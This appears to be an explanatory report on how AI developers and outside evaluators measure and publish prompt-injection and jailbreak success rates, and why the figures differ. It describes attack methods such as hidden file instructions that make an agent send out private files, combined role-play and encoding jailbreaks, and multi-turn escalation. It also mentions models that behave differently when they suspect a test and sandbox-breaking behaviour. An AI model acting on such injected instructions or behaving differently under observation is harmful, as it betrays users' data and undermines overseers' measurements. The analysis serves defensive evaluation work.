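| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts, 81 environments | 0.08% of attempts, 1 environment |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% of attempts, 71 environments | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 environments | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% of attempts, 9 environments | 0 |

Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. It combines the probes, which check what comes into the model, with a classifier that blocks the model's dangerous tool calls. The 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is one success in 1,290 attempts, a large reduction from about 400 successes without safeguards. The further drop from one success to none with Opus 5 could easily be luck.

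Anthropic adds that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. The second layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, 1% would get through, but if they missed the same attacks, 10% would. Anthropic did not publish browser results for each layer alone, so readers can't tell how much the misses overlap.

The auto mode results do not show which model is more robust. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both scored zero, even though attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5 when the safeguards were off. The 3.70% rate is therefore the relevant figure for a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without Anthropic's safeguards. It does not apply to users of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the test ran, because Cowork always has at least the probes switched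 on.

If the 129 environments were a random sample of the situations in which someone might attack a browser agent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attackers succeeding within ten tries in up to about 2.3% of such situations. If a fraction *q* of all situations are vulnerable, the chance that none of the 129 would be is (1 − *q*)^129, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 2.3%. Counting the 1,290 attempts instead would give a lower limit of 0.23%, but ten tries in the same environment are not independent of each other.

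Anthropic selected environments where the agent always sees the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. However, the attacks were probably generated against an earlier model and reused on Opus 5. Anthropic called the test adaptive in July but dropped that word from its next card, explaining that it had generated the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. That explanation covers a revised test with 110 environments, but the July test probably worked the same way. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 with auto mode switched on might do much better than the reported 2.3%.

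### The same model five weeks later

In September, Anthropic published a joint card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards in Fable. It included new results for Opus 5:

| Test of Opus 5 | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, 15 tries | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, with thinking | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios |
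| Coding, with thinking, stronger attacker | not reported | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, with thinking | 0.54% of attempts | 0.18% of attempts |
| Computer use, "without thinking" | 0.39% of attempts | 3.57% of attempts |
| Browser, with thinking, no safeguards | 3.70% of attempts | 2.09% of attempts |

None of the reasons Anthropic gives for these differences is a change in Opus 5 itself.

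The IPI benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan adds attacks from new competitions, and Anthropic had stopped reporting results for models contestants had attacked directly, which let it use more of the data. The larger benchmark seems to have been harder for Claude. The rate for Claude Fable 5 also rose, from the 2.8% The Decoder reported in July to 6.5%.

Anthropic's lead over its rivals also narrowed. In July, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded eight times as often against the best rival as against Opus 5. In September, the best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, less than twice the new figure for Opus 5. Most other rivals had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0%, but that figure is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

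The coding results changed because an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 57% of the requests that testers had sent to Opus 5. Anthropic runs classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and when one blocks a request, the older model answers instead. By September, Anthropic required outside testers to leave these classifiers on, and many of the coding scenarios evidently looked like hacking. The 2.68% is therefore a result for a mixture of two models, one of which is much easier to hijack.

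The effect was greater for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the coding requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those may have been easier because they did not look like hacking. Still, a safeguard against one danger had apparently made another worse, which a test of the model alone would have missed. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. On the IPI benchmark, the switch to an older model made no noticeable difference.

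The change in the table's fifth row comes mostly from a mistake. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because Anthropic had changed the default setting in its API. When Gray Swan corrected this, the success rate for computer use rose to nine times the July figure. Anthropic disclosed the error, which readers of the July card could not have found themselves.

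Gray Swan had also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more diverse attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and at least once in every scenario. The probes cut the success rate to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. So the 0.56% in July depended as much on the limits of the attacker as on the strength of the model, a problem that Schwinn and colleagues described for attacks on language models in general.

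The stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the old version of Shade (2.68% against 9.26%) but worse against the new one (90.93% against 56.87%). Anthropic calls the new test a highly permissive stress test and does not expect such rates in real use, which is fair because a real attacker seldom gets to train on the victim's exact task. Anthropic plans to make the new test the main coding benchmark, so later cards may show much higher rates even if the models improve.

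Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model simply as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

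Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and described the safeguards as equally robust. The blogger thezvi confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Opus 4.8 still answers in some of these cases. If Opus 4.8 now answers fewer coding requests, the success rate for Fable 5.2 could be quite different from the 9.26% for Fable 5.1, even with identical attacks.

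Fable 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models, apart from its twin, Mythos 5.2, to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may treat a strange email more carefully than it would in real use, which would make the measured rate too low.

### What other developers have disclosed

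OpenAI published much less about prompt injection in the spring of 2026. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 had one section on the subject. OpenAI tested the model's connectors, which link the model to outside services, against attacks the company already knew about. It reported a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better.

If this score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 3.7% of them succeeded. The share of browser attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards is also 3.70%, but the two figures come from different tests and don't show that the models were equally robust. OpenAI used known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic used red-teamers' attacks on a browser agent, chosen so that the agent would always see them.

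On the IPI benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.5 had a 20.8% success rate with 15 tries. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure of 3.7%, because much of the gap could come from the number of tries. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about as often with 15 tries, but only 3.1% of the time with one.

Testing a model against known attacks is still worthwhile, because a model that fails them has an obvious problem. But a high score is weak evidence that the model will resist new attacks, as Nasr and colleagues showed with MetaSecAlign.

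In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's recent cards. OpenAI may have run tests that it never published, so a short card does not prove that it did little testing. But customers can't weigh unpublished tests, and the detail in Anthropic's cards lets readers find problems in them. It would be unfair to treat Anthropic's models as less robust because Anthropic published a figure of 91% and OpenAI did not.

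The shared benchmark offers a rough comparison for Google and Meta. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants chose which models to attack and could reuse a trick that had worked elsewhere, so the models did not all face the same attacks. However, the organisers hid the models' names from contestants, and most models faced a similar number of people.

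Anthropic published the later figures for two competitors' models, Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, in its own cards. Gray Swan ran the tests, which makes the figures more credible than if Anthropic had run them, but the benchmark is only partly independent of the companies whose models it tests. AI developers helped sponsor the earlier competition and design its scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic helped write the paper. Having several rivals involved probably makes it harder for any one of them to tilt the test in its own favour.

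Gray Swan also gives each participating developer the full record of attacks on its own models. This helps the developer fix those models, and it may also help its next model do well when Gray Swan tests it on similar attacks. Outsiders get the software for running the scenarios and 95 attacks that worked on an open model, Qwen, but on none of the closed ones. They can try their own attacks, but they can't repeat the published test without asking Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them.

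### The choices behind a number

Before a robustness figure appears in a system card, the developer or its contractor has to decide:

- Which kind of agent to attack. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, with no safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the rate had reached 78.6%.

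- Which attacks to keep. For their first public benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for every combination of model and scenario, whether or not those attacks worked on other models. A benchmark built that way contains more attacks that suit one model, and so puts the models from the competition at a greater disadvantage.

- How many tries to allow. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. The IPI results stop at 15 tries. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave its automated attacker 100 tries in each environment, compared with the ten it allowed in July.

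- What to count as a try. The competition's 3.2% success rate comes from dividing 8,648 successes by about 272,000 attempts. Contestants looked at the agent's response first and asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts. Dividing by that number would give 12.8%.

- Where to set the judge's pass mark. Dziemian and colleagues required a score above 7 out of 10 for hiding the attack. They took this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

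- Which model settings to use. With thinking on, Opus 4.8 was more robust in the July coding test (7.03% of attempts succeeded, against 17.44% with thinking off) but less robust in the browser (31.5% against 17.8%). A developer that tested only one setting could make the same model look better or worse.

- Which safeguards to switch on. In May, the browser success rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards and thinking was 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. In July it was 0.08% with auto mode, while the figure without safeguards stayed at 31.5%.

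- Whether to average over different kinds of agent. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on the IPI benchmark combines 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding agents and 0.0% for agents that use other tools. A customer who wants an agent to click through web forms should plan for the 4.1%.

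## What incentives shape the figures that are published?

Suppose four parties test the bookshop's chatbot. The company that supplies it hopes for a low attack success rate. A consultant working for the supplier hopes for more work next year. A firm that sells spoiler filters hopes for a high rate until the shop buys its filter. A graduate student hopes for a publishable paper, which requires an attack that nearly always works or a defence that hardly ever fails. All four can be honest and still publish different numbers, because each chooses the attacks, the number of tries and the judge, and people tend to stop checking once they have the answer they wanted.

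A motive to distort a figure doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Researchers have documented some of the ways incentives can distort results, but the evidence for others is little more than an analogy.

### Publishing the best of several results

The best evidence on selective reporting by developers comes from a ranking of capability, not robustness. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the organisers turn the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and publish only the score they liked best. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

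This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Each rating depends partly on luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several ratings is probably one of the lucky ones. For *N* equally good versions (with *N* at least 2),

E(highest of *N* ratings) > E(any one rating).

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

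LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it is a weak rebuttal, because a developer who publishes the best of several scores benefits from this noise.

LMArena's objection about the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate the gain from testing several versions of a model, and gives it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulation assumes the versions vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as people kept voting. It also denied favouring large companies, and promised that if a developer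 had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and the paper's lead authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

LMArena's defence works because voting continues after a model's release. A figure in a system card gets no such correction, because the developer does no further testing after publishing it. Suppose the bookshop's supplier has ten versions of its chatbot, and each attack has a 3% chance of succeeding against any of them. If the supplier tries 500 attacks on each version and publishes only the lowest success rate, that rate will average about 1.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't show that any developer has done this with a robustness test, but a reader who saw only the 1.9% couldn't rule it out.

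Developers can also gain from seeing the test's data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the share of Chatbot Arena data went from zero to 70%. The added data helped little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so results on it are weak evidence about a leaderboard where people keep asking new questions. That objection is less reassuring for robustness, because many robustness benchmarks are also fixed sets with automated judges, and Gray Swan gives developers the record of attacks on their own models.

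A developer can also choose how much to disclose. VentureBeat compared what three companies had published about prompt injection by February 2026. In its card for Gemini 3, Google called the model "our most secure model yet" and described improvements over earlier models, but did not give absolute attack success rates. If a company says only that its rate has halved, the rate may have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, but did not show how they changed with repeated attempts.

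### Progress in something else

A figure can be accurate and still have a misleading label. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. If the tests don't, a company can raise its safety scores just by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety without having worked on it.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. For image classifiers,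 they used accuracy on ordinary photographs as the capability score.

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The tests of robustness differed widely:

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs that classifiers find hard (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Language questions chosen to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Ordinary language tasks with typos and rewording (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
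| Jailbreaks by the automated attack GCG | −28.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Gradient attacks on images | −41.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model (TAP) | −42.8% |

A developer could therefore get a better score on ANLI just by building a more capable model. On jailbreak tests, however, more capable models tended to do slightly worse. So the charge of safetywashing fits some older robustness tests well, but not the jailbreak success rates that companies now publish, at least for models from 2024 and earlier.

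Ren and colleagues suggest that companies safetywash to improve their public image and researchers do it to win grants, but their correlations show only that both groups have the opportunity. In the one example they give of a mislabelled result, Google DeepMind used part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. That part had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the test's creators had included it as a plain question-answering exercise for comparison.

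*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on tests of agents, found that whether a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how the test is scored. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks it examined, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is unsafe. The benchmark's official score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

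The official score also has an odd flaw. F1 combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.690.

That beats five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, even though the program does not process any of the text. A developer could improve its model's score by making the model more likely to treat any input as suspicious.

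### Choosing a benchmark and dropping one

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three benchmarks, and the rankings disagreed badly. These three models each came top in one column (higher is safer):

| Model | Recognises harmless records (R-Judge) | Resists prompt injection (InjecAgent) | Doesn't carry out harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
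| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

A company could truthfully advertise any of the three models as the safest of the 18. Llama 3.1 8B has the weakest claim, because AgentHarm's score falls as an agent completes more of a harmful task, so a small model may look safe partly because it isn't capable enough to finish. The benchmarks measure different things, so it isn't a problem in itself that they disagree. The risk is that a company will choose its benchmark after seeing the results.

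Companies also stop using benchmarks. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, ran a leaderboard called *Adversarial Robustness* that ranked models by how often they gave seriously harmful replies to 1,000 prompts written by its own red-teamers. It is now labeled "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". Anthropic has moved from Agent Red Teaming, an older Gray Swan benchmark, to the IPI benchmark. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic also dropped its measure of direct prompt injection from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 because it considered indirect injection the greater danger to businesses.

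Saturation is a good reason to retire a benchmark. If nearly every model resists nearly every attack, the results don't distinguish between models, and continuing to report them would make the models look safer than they are. But whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on how many tries an attacker gets. On the older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with one try but usually did with 100. The benchmark was still useful for measuring resistance to persistent attackers, though that may have changed with later models.

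Changing a measure breaks the time series, even when the change is justified. The difference between a rate on the IPI benchmark with 15 tries and a rate on the older benchmark with 100 tries doesn't measure progress. VentureBeat thought Anthropic's reason for dropping the direct measure was sound, but noted that this made year-to-year comparisons harder.

### Evaluators who need the developer's business

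Outside evaluators may depend on a developer for fees and access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares their position to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if one refused to give the top rating. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient, and many risky securities got top ratings.

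The comparison shows how such a market can fail, but a proven case of an AI evaluator softening its findings would be much stronger evidence. The two markets also differ. Kalkar and colleagues say that qualified AI evaluators are scarce, which should make it harder for a developer to shop around. But there are also few leading developers, so an evaluator who loses one as a client may have trouble replacing it.

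Developers can influence a result through the access and time they give evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to information about the model and demanded results on very short deadlines. A team with three days usually finds fewer successful attacks than the same team with three weeks, so a rushed test tends to produce a lower attack success rate even when the testers are honest. Friendships between evaluators and developers' employees may also matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite other researchers who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and worry that people who share the same ideas about risk will overlook the same problems.

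The proposal for a compulsory fund to pay for more AI evaluations comes from people whose own organisations carry out such evaluations. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Gray Swan's work for Anthropic suggests that not all of a contractor's incentives favour low attack success rates. Gray Swan reported its own labelling mistake and built a stronger attacker, and both made Opus 5 look worse. A company that sells an automated attacker needs it to succeed at least sometimes to attract customers.

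Some developers are now trying to set firmer rules for working with outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators who will work inside the company. Its protocols sensibly cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, but OpenAI still decides which evaluators to invite.

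### Security companies and academics

A company that sells protection gains when other people's models look vulnerable. VentureBeat reported that attacks by the testing firm Promptfoo raised GPT-5.2's failure rate from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. Promptfoo uses "baseline" to mean requests sent without any attack method, so the increase shows that its attacks work. This result is useful to know and also helps Promptfoo advertise the attacks it sells.

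Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* explains why readers should be careful with such numbers, summarising the argument by Chouldechova and colleagues. It recommends that testers report the number of tries and how many an attack typically needs to succeed. It also recommends two of Promptfoo's own attack methods, describing them as among Promptfoo's most efficient.

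The commercial motive matters less when the claim is that an attack is possible. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a hidden instruction in a file could make the agent send a user's private files to an attacker. PromptArmor may well have wanted publicity, but that has no bearing on whether the files were sent.

Firms that sell defences have an incentive to overstate how well their products work when they test them themselves. A filter company wants the unprotected model to fail often and the protected one rarely, so it could gain by running strong attacks without the filter and weak ones with it. Developers who sell safeguards have the same incentive.

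Academics usually have no product to sell, but they need publishable results. Promptfoo keeps a database of more than 400 papers on attacks, and says it regularly can't reproduce a success rate without working out details that the paper left out. However, it gives no count and sells a tool that it says will fix the problem. Better evidence comes from two comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. In each, the original researchers gave the more interesting attack many tries and the alternative only one. That made their results look stronger, but it doesn't show bad faith, since both teams published enough detail for others to notice.

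Stopping early can also produce a striking result. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. A paper reporting a trade-off between two kinds of safety would probably have attracted attention. They went on to test 18 models, and the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative. They reported that their initial finding had disappeared, although researchers have little incentive to publish such results.

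### When one firm has several roles

These four groups overlap. Gray Swan supplies the attacker that Anthropic uses, runs competitions that developers help sponsor, and tests rival models on the resulting benchmark. Scale AI's leaderboard had a similar problem. The company disclosed that its red-teamers had trained mostly on three models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this could affect the results in either direction. Developers might already have trained those models on Scale's past attacks, but the red-teamers also knew the models' particular weaknesses. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Scale as a private evaluator, one that hides at least part of how it tests, so outsiders can't easily tell which effect was larger.

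In February 2026, VentureBeat called Promptfoo's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "independent", and in March OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo. The purchase has gone through, and Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that developers also use Promptfoo's tools to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and Google.

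OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used Promptfoo's tools. Promptfoo has promised to keep its testing software open source and continue supporting other companies' models. Open code is a safeguard because anyone can inspect the attacks and run them against OpenAI's models, but it doesn't determine which attacks Promptfoo's staff will develop next or whether they would still publish a result like the 78.5%.

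OpenAI's later purchase of Promptfoo doesn't make the earlier test less accurate. But readers of that test should know who now owns Promptfoo, and not count its future tests of OpenAI's models as third-party evaluations. More such purchases may follow. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes security flaws in open-source software.

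### Reasons to publish bad news

Developers seem to care about more than looking good. Anthropic has published attack success rates of 78.6% for Opus 4.6 and 91% for Opus 5, as well as tests on which a newer model did worse than an older one. VentureBeat advised companies to ask every supplier for similar figures and wrote that procurement teams were starting to do so, though it gave no examples. If enough buyers ask, a developer that publishes nothing may lose sales to one that publishes poor results.

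Publishing unflattering figures can also be good marketing. A high attack success rate is less embarrassing when it belongs to last year's model, or to a model tested without the safeguards that the developer offers alongside it. Such a figure is just as useful to readers, but publishing it doesn't prove that the developer is impartial.

Misleading claims can also backfire. The version of Llama 4 that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena was not the version Meta released, and the blogger Simon Willison called the result a "leaderboard scandal". It embarrassed both Meta and the leaderboard's organisers, although nobody seems to have measured the damage. Fear of exposure deters misleading claims most when outsiders can test the released model against the claim, and it should deter them less when the attacks are private and the tested configuration isn't for sale.

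### Telling distortion from honest disagreement

Honest differences in method should sometimes help the publisher and sometimes hurt it. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt published attacks, some did better than the original papers had reported and others did worse, which is hard to reconcile with widespread exaggeration. Errors in one direction are more suspicious, but they are not always evidence of distortion. Re-tests of defences nearly always give worse results than the originals, and this would happen even if every author were scrupulous, because the re-testers use better attacks. Running the same attack again is a fairer check on an author's honesty.

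It also matters whether the tester chose the method before seeing the results. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of data collection, but they call all their findings exploratory because nobody outside the team recorded the dates and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. Few companies are this careful when they report benchmark results in launch announcements.

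A developer that replaces a test can run at least one model on both versions. Anthropic did this with Opus 5, reporting results for the old and new versions of Gray Swan's coding attacker in the same card, even though the new version made the model look far worse. A company trying to hide a decline would be more likely to drop the old test without any overlap.

Selective reporting is the hardest of these problems to detect from outside, because the evidence is in the unpublished results. If the bookshop's supplier published the rates for all ten versions of its chatbot, readers would see one rate of 1.9% and nine higher ones, and would correctly guess that the true rate was closer to 3%.

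## What have outside evaluators found, and does it match the developers' figures?

The supplier's unpublished results would matter less if someone independent tested the chatbot that customers use. Several outside groups did this for leading AI models in 2026, and they broadly agreed about which companies' models were easiest to jailbreak that summer. But they hardly ever measured the same quantity as the developers, so their results confirm very few of the developers' published figures.

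### One jailbreak for a whole subject

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in June and July through the companies' APIs (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests about a subject. A person who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon has dozens of questions to ask, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them isn't much use.

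The testers started with 67 techniques, such as giving the model a role to play or disguising the text in an encoding. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The testers could combine them in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All the attacks were static, meaning nobody rewrote one after seeing how a model responded.

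The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, and explosive threats, and cyberattacks. An AI model drafted most of the requests, and outside experts checked the more technical half.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 new ones. If it succeeded on fewer than half in either round, they dropped it from that domain. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak.

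| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks (of 500) | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored their attacks to any particular model. Someone who knows which techniques tend to work would therefore barely need to search for a universal jailbreak.

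The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI overstated this result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where it wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. Even the expert's attacks included no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

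### What a count of zero can hide

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that both models resist attacks of this kind, but such a jailbreak could still exist. If 300,000 of 100 million possible combinations (0.3%) were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05.

The judge also makes a universal jailbreak harder to find than the 75% threshold suggests. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to score replies for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and checked its verdicts on 600 replies that people had labelled. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks, but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If a fraction *α* of an attack's replies are real successes, these error rates give

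measured success rate = 0.764*α* + 0.023(1 − *α*),

which reaches 75% only when *α* is about 98%. An attack that really worked on 90% of requests would get a measured rate of about 69% and wouldn't count.

The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The effect on the two strongest models is harder to estimate because the human check used earlier Claude and GPT models. Attacks on those rarely succeeded, so the judge had few successes to miss.

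Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a confidently worded but useless recipe could count as a success. They argue this is unlikely to change the ranking, and the gap between 448 and zero is large.

FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 two weeks after Anthropic re-released it with a repaired safeguard, and this timing helped the model. According to F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, Anthropic first released the model on 9 June, and Amazon's researchers described a technique that got it to write code for breaking into software. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model worldwide for 18 days. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the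 time.

### Attackers who keep talking

FAR.AI's attackers never changed their approach after a refusal, but researchers at Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, tested attackers who did. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each of 15 closed models 2,006 separate prompts. They also analysed about 466 attacks per model in longer conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into parts or escalate gradually.

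These are their attack success rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

On single prompts, Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were almost equally vulnerable. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest, a difference that their single-prompt scores did not predict.

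Conley and Chang attribute such changes to the difference between one message and several, but the Amazon results suggest that the tests differed in another way too. Extra messages shouldn't make the same goal harder to achieve, because an attacker can always open the conversation with the prompt that would have worked on its own. The two tests probably used different goals, or attacks of different strength. Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates in its collection. The table therefore shows that the ranking depends on the test, but not how much of the change came from the extra messages.

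The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is cleaner because only the reasoning setting changed. With reasoning on, the attack success rate in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Conley and Chang hadn't seen this effect in any of the public benchmarks or model cards they reviewed. They want developers to disclose how such settings affect safety.

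Reasoning doesn't always make models more robust, though. In Anthropic's July tests, reasoning made Opus 4.8 more robust as a coding agent but less robust in a browser. For jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues say higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to break. They ran Grok 4.5 at its highest level, where it had 448 universal jailbreaks, so it may be more vulnerable for users who choose a lower level.

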